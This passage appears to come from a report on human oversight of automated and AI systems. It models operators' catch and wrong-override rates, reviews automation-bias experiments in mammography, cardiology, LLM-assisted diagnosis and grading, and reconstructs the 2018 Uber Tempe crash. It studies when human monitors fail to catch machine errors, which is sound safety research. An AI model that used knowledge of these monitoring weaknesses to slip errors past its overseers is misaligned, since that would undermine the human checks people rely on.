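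The vertical bar means "given that". The equation holds however strongly the machine influences the reader, because the two conditional probabilities already include that influence. However, someone has to measure both probabilities while the reader is using the machine.

P(human fails | machine wrong) is one minus the operator's catch rate, and P(human fails | machine right) is the operator's wrong-override rate. The last product in the equation is the rate of joint failure.

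Some cases are harder than others, so Strigini and colleagues apply the equation to each class of cases separately and then average the results, weighting each class by how common it is. Their example uses made-up numbers of a realistic size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
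| Reader misses it when the machine is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it when the machine is right | 14% | 40% |

For easy cancers, the probability of failure is 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07, or 0.143. For difficult ones, it is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41, or 0.605. Weighting these by each type's share of the cancers in the trial gives an overall failure probability of 0.235. In the field, where difficult cancers are rarer, it is 0.189. The machine and the readers are the same in both settings, so the whole difference comes from the mix of cases. A trial with too few difficult cases would make the system look safer than it is.

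### Which improvements to the machine help

Suppose the developers can cut the software's missed cancers to a tenth, but only in one of the two classes. Under the model, difficult cancers are the better choice, even though easy cancers are nine times as common in the field. The bottom row, for a machine that never misses, follows from the same equation.

| Machine | Failure in the trial | Failure in the field |
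|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times fewer misses on easy cancers | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times fewer misses on difficult cancers | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| No misses at all | 0.192 | 0.166 |

The improvement on easy cancers achieves almost nothing because readers hardly need the software for them. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the software is right and 18% when it is wrong, a difference of 4 percentage points. On difficult cancers the difference is 50 points. Strigini and colleagues call this difference the importance index, t. It indicates how closely the reader's success depends on the machine's.

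Even with perfect software, the same readers would miss 16.6% of cancers in the field, because that is the average probability that a reader fails when the machine is right. In this example, the software had correctly marked about three-quarters of the cancers that readers missed in the field, so a hospital that wants to find those cancers has to improve the readers' judgment or the way they use the marks.

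The equation can also be written with averages over all the cases:

P(system fails) = average P(human fails | machine right) + average P(machine wrong) × average t + covariance

The covariance here measures whether the machine tends to fail on the classes of cases where t is high. In the field, the three terms come to 0.166, 0.009 and 0.014. An analyst who knew only the averages would leave out the last term and predict a failure probability of 0.175 instead of 0.189. The omitted covariance accounts for more than half of the harm that the machine's misses cause. In the field, the machine misses 10.4% of the cancers and the readers miss 18.9%. Multiplying these rates gives a larger error, predicting joint failure on 2.0% of cancers when the correct figure is 4.8%.

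t can be high even when the machine isn't misleading anyone. A class labelled "difficult" may contain some cancers that both the reader and the software usually find and others that both usually miss. Readers would then fail more often when the machine is wrong, even if they ignored it. One way to separate the two explanations is to have the same people read the same images with and without the software, as in the Nottingham mammography experiment.

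The predictions for better machines also assume that readers will react to right and wrong output as they did before. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers who notice an improvement may become less careful. They think this may not matter much in screening, because cancers are so rare that readers have little chance to notice how many the software misses. An operator who sees the machine's mistakes every day could adjust to an improvement much sooner.

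### When an operator makes the machine safer

The same two rates also determine whether a machine is safer with an operator than without one.

Let m be the machine's failure rate, c the operator's catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. Alone, the machine fails on a share m of the cases. With an operator, two kinds of error remain: the machine's errors that the operator misses, m × (1 − c), and right answers that the operator spoils, (1 − m) × w. The operator reduces the total number of errors only if:

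m × c > (1 − m) × w

The operator reduces total errors only if the machine's failure rate times the catch rate exceeds its success rate times the wrong-override rate. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 decisions when the operator catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides one in 200 of its correct answers.

| | Machine fails 1% of the time | Machine fails 0.1% of the time |
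|---|---|---|
| Errors without an operator | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machine errors the operator misses | 400 | 40 |
| Right answers the operator spoils | 495 | 500 |
| Errors with an operator | 895 | 540 |

The operator barely lowers the weaker machine's error rate and raises the better one's about fivefold. The break-even point is a machine error rate of about 0.8%. As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the pair's approaches w, the same floor as in the earlier model.

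There is some evidence that adding an operator can also do harm in practice. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports on research in which having a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decision-making but made the decisions less accurate.

The condition counts every error as equally costly, which is rarely true. Suppose that an error the operator catches would have done k times as much harm as an error the operator introduces. The operator then reduces total harm if:

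k × m × c > (1 − m) × w

With the machine that fails 0.1% of the time, the operator reduces total harm only if k is greater than about 8.3. The ratio could easily be that high for a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands, since refusing a harmless command may waste a few minutes, while approving the wrong one could delete a database. But if a wrong override does twice as much harm as the errors the operator catches, k is 0.5, and the operator increases total harm even with the machine that fails 1% of the time.

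The designer should also consider how harmful errors are when measuring the catch rate. An operator may catch 60% of all errors by correcting many trivial ones and still miss most of the dangerous ones, so it is better to calculate m, c and w separately for each kind of error and then add up the harm. The designer should choose the weights before seeing the results, because a large enough k can justify almost any operator.

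### When a better machine does not make the system safer

The break-even calculation for the better machine kept the operator's behaviour fixed, but the catch rate may fall when the machine improves. Suppose a machine fails on 5% of cases and the operator catches 80% of the failures, so 1% of cases end in an uncaught failure. A new version fails on only 2% of cases, but the operator trusts it more and catches only 50% of the failures. Uncaught failures are still 1% of cases, so the people who depend on the system are no safer, even though the machine fails less than half as often.

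This kind of reliance may especially affect experienced people. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters either better or worse AI advice on job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately, and this effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) used a theoretical model to show that an organisation that needs its staff to stay engaged may have reason to invest less in the AI's reliability. Investing less in reliability would be an odd first choice for a safety-critical system, since the organisation could instead try to keep the catch rate up or, if the machine is good enough, do without the operator.

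The catch rate can also fall even if the operator is as attentive as before, because an improved machine may leave only the errors that are hardest to catch. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate program with its own laser scanner braked if it detected an imminent collision. The study compared an earlier version of the network with one that had received more training.

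| Average over four traffic conditions | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The later network drove better, but the whole car became less safe. If the researchers had assumed that the monitor would keep preventing the same share of crashes, they would have predicted about 0.107 crashes per km, far below the actual figure. The monitor was a fixed program, so it could not have become complacent. It prevented a smaller share of crashes because the later network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor could handle.

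Terrosi and colleagues used a deliberately immature car that crashed far more often than any real one, and they do not claim that such reversals are common. They established that a developer cannot rule them out without retesting the whole system after each change to the machine. The same effect could occur with a human monitor, and complacency could add to it.

Retraining can also create new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detected attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But in a test of about 170,000 items, the retrained network got 784 wrong that the original had got right. An operator who has learned from experience where the machine is reliable may be least likely to check such items.

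### How process safety gives credit for an operator

Engineers in the chemical industry have long estimated the reliability of human safeguards, usually with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong that could lead to an accident, then multiplies this frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. If a valve sticks once in ten years, an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the estimate is one accident in 10,000 years.

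The operator's figure is a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a task when it is needed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), typically assumes 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system. The lowest figure it accepts is 0.01, for sites that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keep checking that these work. In the terms used for AI systems, 0.1 is a catch rate of 90%.

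A plant has to earn this credit. Under HSE's guidance for safety-related alarms, the alarm should be independent of the process control system, stay in view while it is active, and have a simple written response that the operator has practised. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept 0.1 without further calculation only if all of the following are true:

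- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- There are explicit criteria and instructions for the response.
- The response does not involve several people.
- The operator can see whether the action is working.

They give no credit for an operator who has to correct their own earlier mistake, because the fatigue or faulty instructions that caused it may still be there. They also want plants to support the figure with evidence such as drill records. When these conditions are met, they consider a human response a very good safeguard. Instruments fail too, and a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

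Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, applies LOPA to a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure gets too high. Wen uses "AI" broadly, and the machine here is mostly conventional automatic control. The analysis assumes that some disturbance is always present, so the probability of an accident is the product of the probabilities of four failures.

| Layer | Probability of failure |
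|---|---|
| Automatic process control | 0.01 |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic safety system | 0.01 |
| Manual shutdown | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.0000001 (one in ten million) |

Two of the four layers depend on a human. If the same person is responsible for both, and whatever made them miss the alarm also stops them from shutting the plant down, the manual shutdown adds no protection. The probability is then one in 100,000, a hundred times higher.

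Wen also modelled the vessel with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each probability can depend on others. It included causes of machine failure, such as faulty sensors and lost power, and causes of human error, such as fatigue, time pressure and poor training. The probability of an accident ranged from 7.6 in a million under the best assumptions to 110 in a million under the worst, roughly 76 to 1,100 times the LOPA result. Some of the gap comes from different inputs, including much less reliable sensors, and Wen based these inputs partly on expert judgment. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of dependence between the layers, but it indicates that the LOPA product deserves little confidence.

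*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports that it is difficult to demonstrate that an operator is independent of the other layers of protection. The operator may depend on the same sensor as the control system, or be busy with something else when the alarm sounds. HSE would refuse credit for the operator in such cases. Chambers also found that companies made optimistic claims about human reliability and rarely analysed the tasks that operators perform.

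A deeper objection is that the method treats the operator like equipment with a fixed failure rate. Engineers calculate a part's average probability of failure from how often it breaks and how long it goes between tests, so they know that less testing means more risk, but for the operator they generally substitute a single human error probability. Chambers asks how anyone would establish that operators remain as reliable as first estimated. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* does not say what reliability to assign to an operator, and warns that methods for estimating it require expertise and are prone to user error.

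These problems are worse for an operator who checks an AI system. A plant operator has an alarm to signal a problem, but a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool usually looks just like a right one. The tool may also direct the operator's attention, so the check lacks the independence that LOPA requires. And the operator's catch rate can change with each new version of the machine. A hospital or software company therefore has no good reason to borrow the chemical industry's figure of 0.1 and should measure the catch rate with its own operators and machine.

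Chambers adds that concentrating on the figure for operator failure can distract engineers from looking for other barriers. Before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risks. Afterwards, operators kept both jobs, but the industry added a final electromechanical layer of protection.

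## Measuring how operators act on wrong advice

To measure how people act on wrong advice, an experimenter needs to know which advice is wrong and what people would have decided without it. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka established the model for such experiments with flight simulations. Mosier's team, which introduced the term "automation bias", observed pilots on a simulated flight and found both omission and commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and a colleague then found the same errors in students who monitored simulated flight instruments. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews this work.

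The students knew that their automated aid could fail and that every other instrument was completely reliable, so they could have caught the aid's errors by comparing the two. Students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it when the aid worked, but made more errors on the occasions when it failed. Many followed the aid even when the other instruments contradicted it.

Omission and commission errors are worth counting separately, because a person can be prone to one and not the other. Alberdi and colleagues borrow two terms for this distinction from the researcher Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting when the machine gives a warning, and reliance, in this narrow sense, means doing nothing because it gives none. A radiologist may dismiss most of the software's marks and still rarely look closely at a scan that has none. Asking only how much the radiologist trusts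 the software would not reveal this.

### Why careful people follow wrong advice

Mosier and Skitka's team attributed the errors, especially the omission errors, to complacency or reduced vigilance. Alberdi and colleagues think complacency is only one of several causes. They studied software from the early 2000s that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Its designers meant a mark only as a reminder to look at an area, and left it to the reader to judge whether the area was cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest three ways in which such software could make a reader miss a cancer they would have found alone:

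- Reduced search: the reader does not examine the whole image, for example because the software has marked nothing on it.
- Giving the marks more weight than intended: the reader decides to call the woman back, sees that the software has not marked the area, and changes the decision. The instructions for the software forbade this.
- A raised threshold for acting without a mark: the reader notices a borderline feature that would normally be enough to call the woman back, but now wants stronger signs unless the software marks it too.

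Reduced search is the only one of the three cases in which the reader fails to look. In the other two, the reader has seen the cancer but misjudged it, so an instruction to look more carefully would not help.

Conscientious readers can behave this way too. Software tuned to find more cancers usually also marks more healthy tissue, and a reader who examines every false mark has less time and attention for the rest of the image. Such a reader can even overlook a correct mark if it is surrounded by obviously false ones. Raising the threshold for calling women back can also be sensible. A screening programme can call back only a limited number, so if the software draws attention to more suspicious areas, readers have to become stricter somewhere. They may then find more cancers in total while missing a few that they would have caught alone.

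Relying on the absence of marks is often reasonable too. In a British trial of this software, each set of 60 cases contained six to eleven unmarked healthy cases and only one or two unmarked cancers, so an unmarked case was usually healthy.

Operators who distrust an aid may behave the same way. A reader may have a low opinion of software that keeps marking healthy tissue and still find it reassuring when it marks nothing. People may also rely on an aid they distrust when they are very unsure about a case and have no better information. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were hard to detect. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that busy operators knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks.

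Alberdi and colleagues present these mechanisms as plausible conjectures and do not estimate how much each contributes. They argue that a designer who assumes complacency and trains operators to avoid it may leave the main cause unaddressed.

### A mammography aid that hindered the strongest readers

In the British trial, 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms with and without the software. On average, the software did not significantly change their accuracy. But it missed only about 16 cancers, too few to study in detail how readers respond to its misses.

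In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with the software's marks and found only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to see, so they showed the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers.

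| Type of case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly right. Readers without the software found 68% of the cancers, less than the roughly 80% usually found in practice, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers still found only 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software, compared with 54% without it.

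The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers, so its readers may have been more reluctant to call women back for some other reason. But differences in qualifications probably don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

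Some readers did not notice how often the software failed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) returned to the original trial to see whether the software had helped some decisions and hindered others, leaving the average roughly unchanged. They measured each reader's ability without the software as the share of cancers the reader called back minus the share of healthy women called back. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They then used a regression model to estimate how the software's effect varied with ability and difficulty.

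The software raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). But the six strongest readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), from about 40% to about 26%. The weaker readers found 29% of these difficult cancers without the software, so the strongest readers lost their whole advantage on them.

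The second result comes from only six readers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. People with the best scores in one round tend to score lower in another, whatever the conditions. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence on the result, because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), so it is weak evidence that the influence was small.

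The pattern is also to be expected because bad advice causes few additional misses among weak readers, who would miss most difficult cancers anyway, but can dissuade strong readers from correct decisions. An organisation that tests an aid only on average readers and average cases could overlook this harm.

### What eye-tracking adds

In the Nottingham mammography experiment, readers' median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. On these cancers, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.47 fixations per second without the AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of about 6%. This fall seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found alone, unless they skipped exactly the areas that mattered. They may well have looked at some of the cancers they missed and judged them harmless.

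A normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie is consistent with this. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI. The AI placed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, but only two readers marked anything when they read it with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to call anyone back by the second round, when they always had the AI. This would explain both the missed cancers and the better results on healthy cases. However, Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which a general change between rounds would not explain. Hall also notes that the study used one company's software and that the readers, though experienced with mammograms, had little experience with AI.

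### When a trusted AI gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI with a good reputation starts to fail. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

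Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they judged the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The team expected this second procedure, which researchers call cognitive forcing, to protect the physicians from bad advice.

Across both groups, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the judge-first group, the answers physicians gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate. The recordings had therefore not become harder, and physicians who started with a correct answer often changed it after seeing the AI's.

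In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because the AI was wrong on every recording in that block, these figures are also catch rates. Each group had only 24 people, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it shows that the procedure cannot be relied on to protect people.

Physicians in the judge-first group also became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in it.

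Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students. Participants had almost no information about the patients beyond the recordings. The AI's accuracy always declined in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have influenced the results. The last block combined two faults, so it cannot show how physicians would have reacted to either alone.

### Wrong advice from a language model

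A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a fluent explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

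Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

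The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also does not show whether the course helped, since everyone took it. It does show that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

### When only the label changes

Part of the problem may be that people accept any answer they are given, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. For some teachers, four parts were correct and the work deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. For others, only one part was correct and the work deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher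 that the mark came from a colleague or that it came from an algorithm, choosing between the two at random, and then asked what mark the work deserved.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points away if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the algorithm label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to this gap. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

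The label mattered, but the teachers' error was large even without it. The original mark was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up almost 1.5 points from the fair mark. They had a list from which they could work out the answer, so a lack of information doesn't explain the error well. Much of what looks like automation bias in other experiments may be ordinary anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees.

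Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the AI's perceived competence. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below a human grader's. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying their choice. The clearer result is that people can defer more to an AI's harsh marks than to a human's while considering the AI a worse grader, much as mammogram readers can rely on software they distrust.

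### When operators reject good advice

In Schlicker and colleagues' first block, the physicians who used the AI also rejected some of its correct answers. The AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, but these physicians were right only 81% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every answer. They must have rejected between about 10% of its correct answers, if they never caught its one error, and about 21%, if they always caught it.

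Experts can also stick to a wrong diagnosis when the machine offers the right one. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, but it also flagged some moderate cases, so its warning was not proof. With its help, the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly. Most of their errors involved patients with a low pressure difference across the valve, which can make a severe narrowing look milder.

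Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar problem among radiologists, whose performance did not improve on average when they saw AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, the error the previous section called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI.

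Training that only warns operators about automation bias could teach them to doubt correct advice too, and so to override it more often. An experiment therefore has to include enough correct advice to measure the wrong-override rate (how often operators override correct advice) as well as the catch rate (how often they catch wrong advice).

### What raises or lowers reliance

Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice, but not consistently. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

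This seems to conflict with Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that the aid hindered the strongest readers, but the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues grouped readers by experience, Povyakalo and colleagues by how well they performed without the aid. An expert may be more likely than a novice to resist bad advice and still lose more correct answers on difficult cases, because the novice would have got those wrong anyway. Confidence with technology is not a safeguard either. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were comfortable with technology, though the differences from other teachers were uncertain.

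Heavy workload gives people a reason to rely on the machine, and the machine can add to that workload. In the Nottingham experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. But lighter workloads alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because people also follow wrong advice when they have time. Schlicker and colleagues let physicians replay each recording as often as they liked, and the physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case.

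Evidence is mixed on whether people defer less to an AI when they form their own view before seeing its recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the recommendation first. Explanations from a language model influenced physicians especially strongly when shown first. The heart-sound trial found no such benefit from judging first, possibly because doing so ensures that people have an opinion but does not make them confident enough to keep it. In 2009, Alberdi and colleagues warned that recording a provisional decision first might fail if the reader's problem is a raised threshold, or if the extra step adds time pressure.

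The kind of error matters at least as much as who the operator is. In the 2004 mammography experiment, the gap between readers with and without the software was 25 percentage points for cancers without marks and 13 points for cancers on films marked in the wrong places. A misplaced mark at least gives the reader a reason to examine the film. The Nottingham readers also handled the AI's false alarms better than its misses. Readers can inspect and reject a false alarm, but a miss gives them no sign of where to look.

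False alarms can still do harm, since the inexperienced readers in the brain-aneurysm study described earlier accepted many of them. The teachers had trouble even though the algorithm gave them a mark and they could see the evidence that it was wrong. They deferred more to the algorithm only when its mark was too harsh, perhaps because a harsh marker seems more competent.

### How far laboratory results carry over to practice

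The experiments used far more wrong advice than most operators would see at work, and compared its effects with different things.

| Experiment | How much advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Software missed 20 of 30 cancers | Other readers without the software |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | The same readers without AI, six weeks earlier |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 1, 4, 5 and then 10 of every 10 recordings | Earlier blocks, and half the physicians' own first answers |
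| Language-model trial | 3 of 6 cases | Physicians with error-free advice |
| Goulas and colleagues | The only mark each teacher saw | The same mark, attributed to a colleague |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | The same readers with correct advice |

Only a comparison with unaided people can show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. Dratsch and colleagues' experienced readers, for instance, had an accuracy of 82.3% with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones, but that difference includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave them. Ranking the experiments by the size of their effects would be a mistake.

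The high proportion of disease in these tests also matters. Alberdi and colleagues cite research showing that radiologists' judgments depend on how common a disease is in the cases they see, and that mammogram readers' accuracy in a test correlates poorly with their accuracy at work. Their comparison avoids part of this problem because both groups saw the same films, but the effect of wrong advice might still be larger or smaller where cancer is rare.

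Operators may do worse in practice than in experiments because an AI that is almost always right gives them few opportunities to learn how it fails. Schlicker and colleagues also expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder. But operators may do better, since a physician at work can examine the patient, read the history and ask a colleague, and has more at stake than a participant in an experiment. Nobody can tell from the existing studies which influences are stronger in a particular hospital.

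Even a large effect in the laboratory may be modest overall. Suppose that an AI misses one cancer in ten, and that readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Nottingham. Their sensitivity across all cancers would then fall by 3.2 points. If the AI also raised their sensitivity on the rest by more than about 3.6 points, they would find more cancers in total. Screening programmes can therefore benefit from AI even if automation bias is common among their readers. In an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, though the difference was not significant.

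The laboratory results are most relevant when a familiar AI changes. The readers in the 2004 experiment had learned in the earlier trial that the software found most cancers, and nobody told them that it would miss two-thirds of the cancers in the new set. Something similar could happen after an update to the software or to the X-ray machine that supplies its images. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook such a change.

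## Checking whether the operator can take over in time

A standby operator, such as the driver of a car that steers itself, has limited time to take over, whereas a radiologist who is unsure about a scan can usually take another look. The designer of a system with a standby operator therefore needs to compare how long the operator needs to take over with how long the situation allows.

Taking over means noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. In a car heading for an obstacle, all of this has to happen early enough to leave room for braking. Suppose the car is moving at speed v, would reach the obstacle in T seconds at that speed, and can slow down at a rate a. The driver can stop in time only if:

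noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ T − v / (2a)

The braking distance is v² / (2a), and dividing it by v gives the last term. At 44 mph, with hard braking on a dry road (0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared), that term is 1.1 seconds.

| Driver's first cue, in seconds before impact | Seconds left to notice, understand, decide and act |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 |
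| 0.2 | None; braking should have begun 0.9 seconds earlier |

The braking term is proportional to speed, so at 75 mph it is 1.9 seconds. The formula is strict, because braking too late to stop still reduces the impact speed and may give a pedestrian time to walk clear. The cue times in the table come from the investigation of a fatal crash in which the operator's only alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

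### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
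|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible | Looking down |
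| About 1 | Holds back from braking and gives no alert | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and often treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

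The design of the handover would have been a problem even if the software had been better at recognising people. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software identified an emergency, it waited for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After that second, if braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

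The Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because both used radars on the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, even if the driver did nothing. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

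An alert at the start of the one-second wait would have left the operator only 0.1 seconds to respond in time to stop. To be much use, the alert would have had to sound when the classification began to switch back and forth, 3.8 seconds before impact, which would have left 2.7 seconds. But software at that stage of development probably switched between classifications for many harmless objects too, so alerting the operator each time could have produced the false alarms Uber wanted to avoid.

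The operator was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance that a car going 44 mph covers in almost ten seconds. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably expected to see someone, but even half that distance would have been enough.

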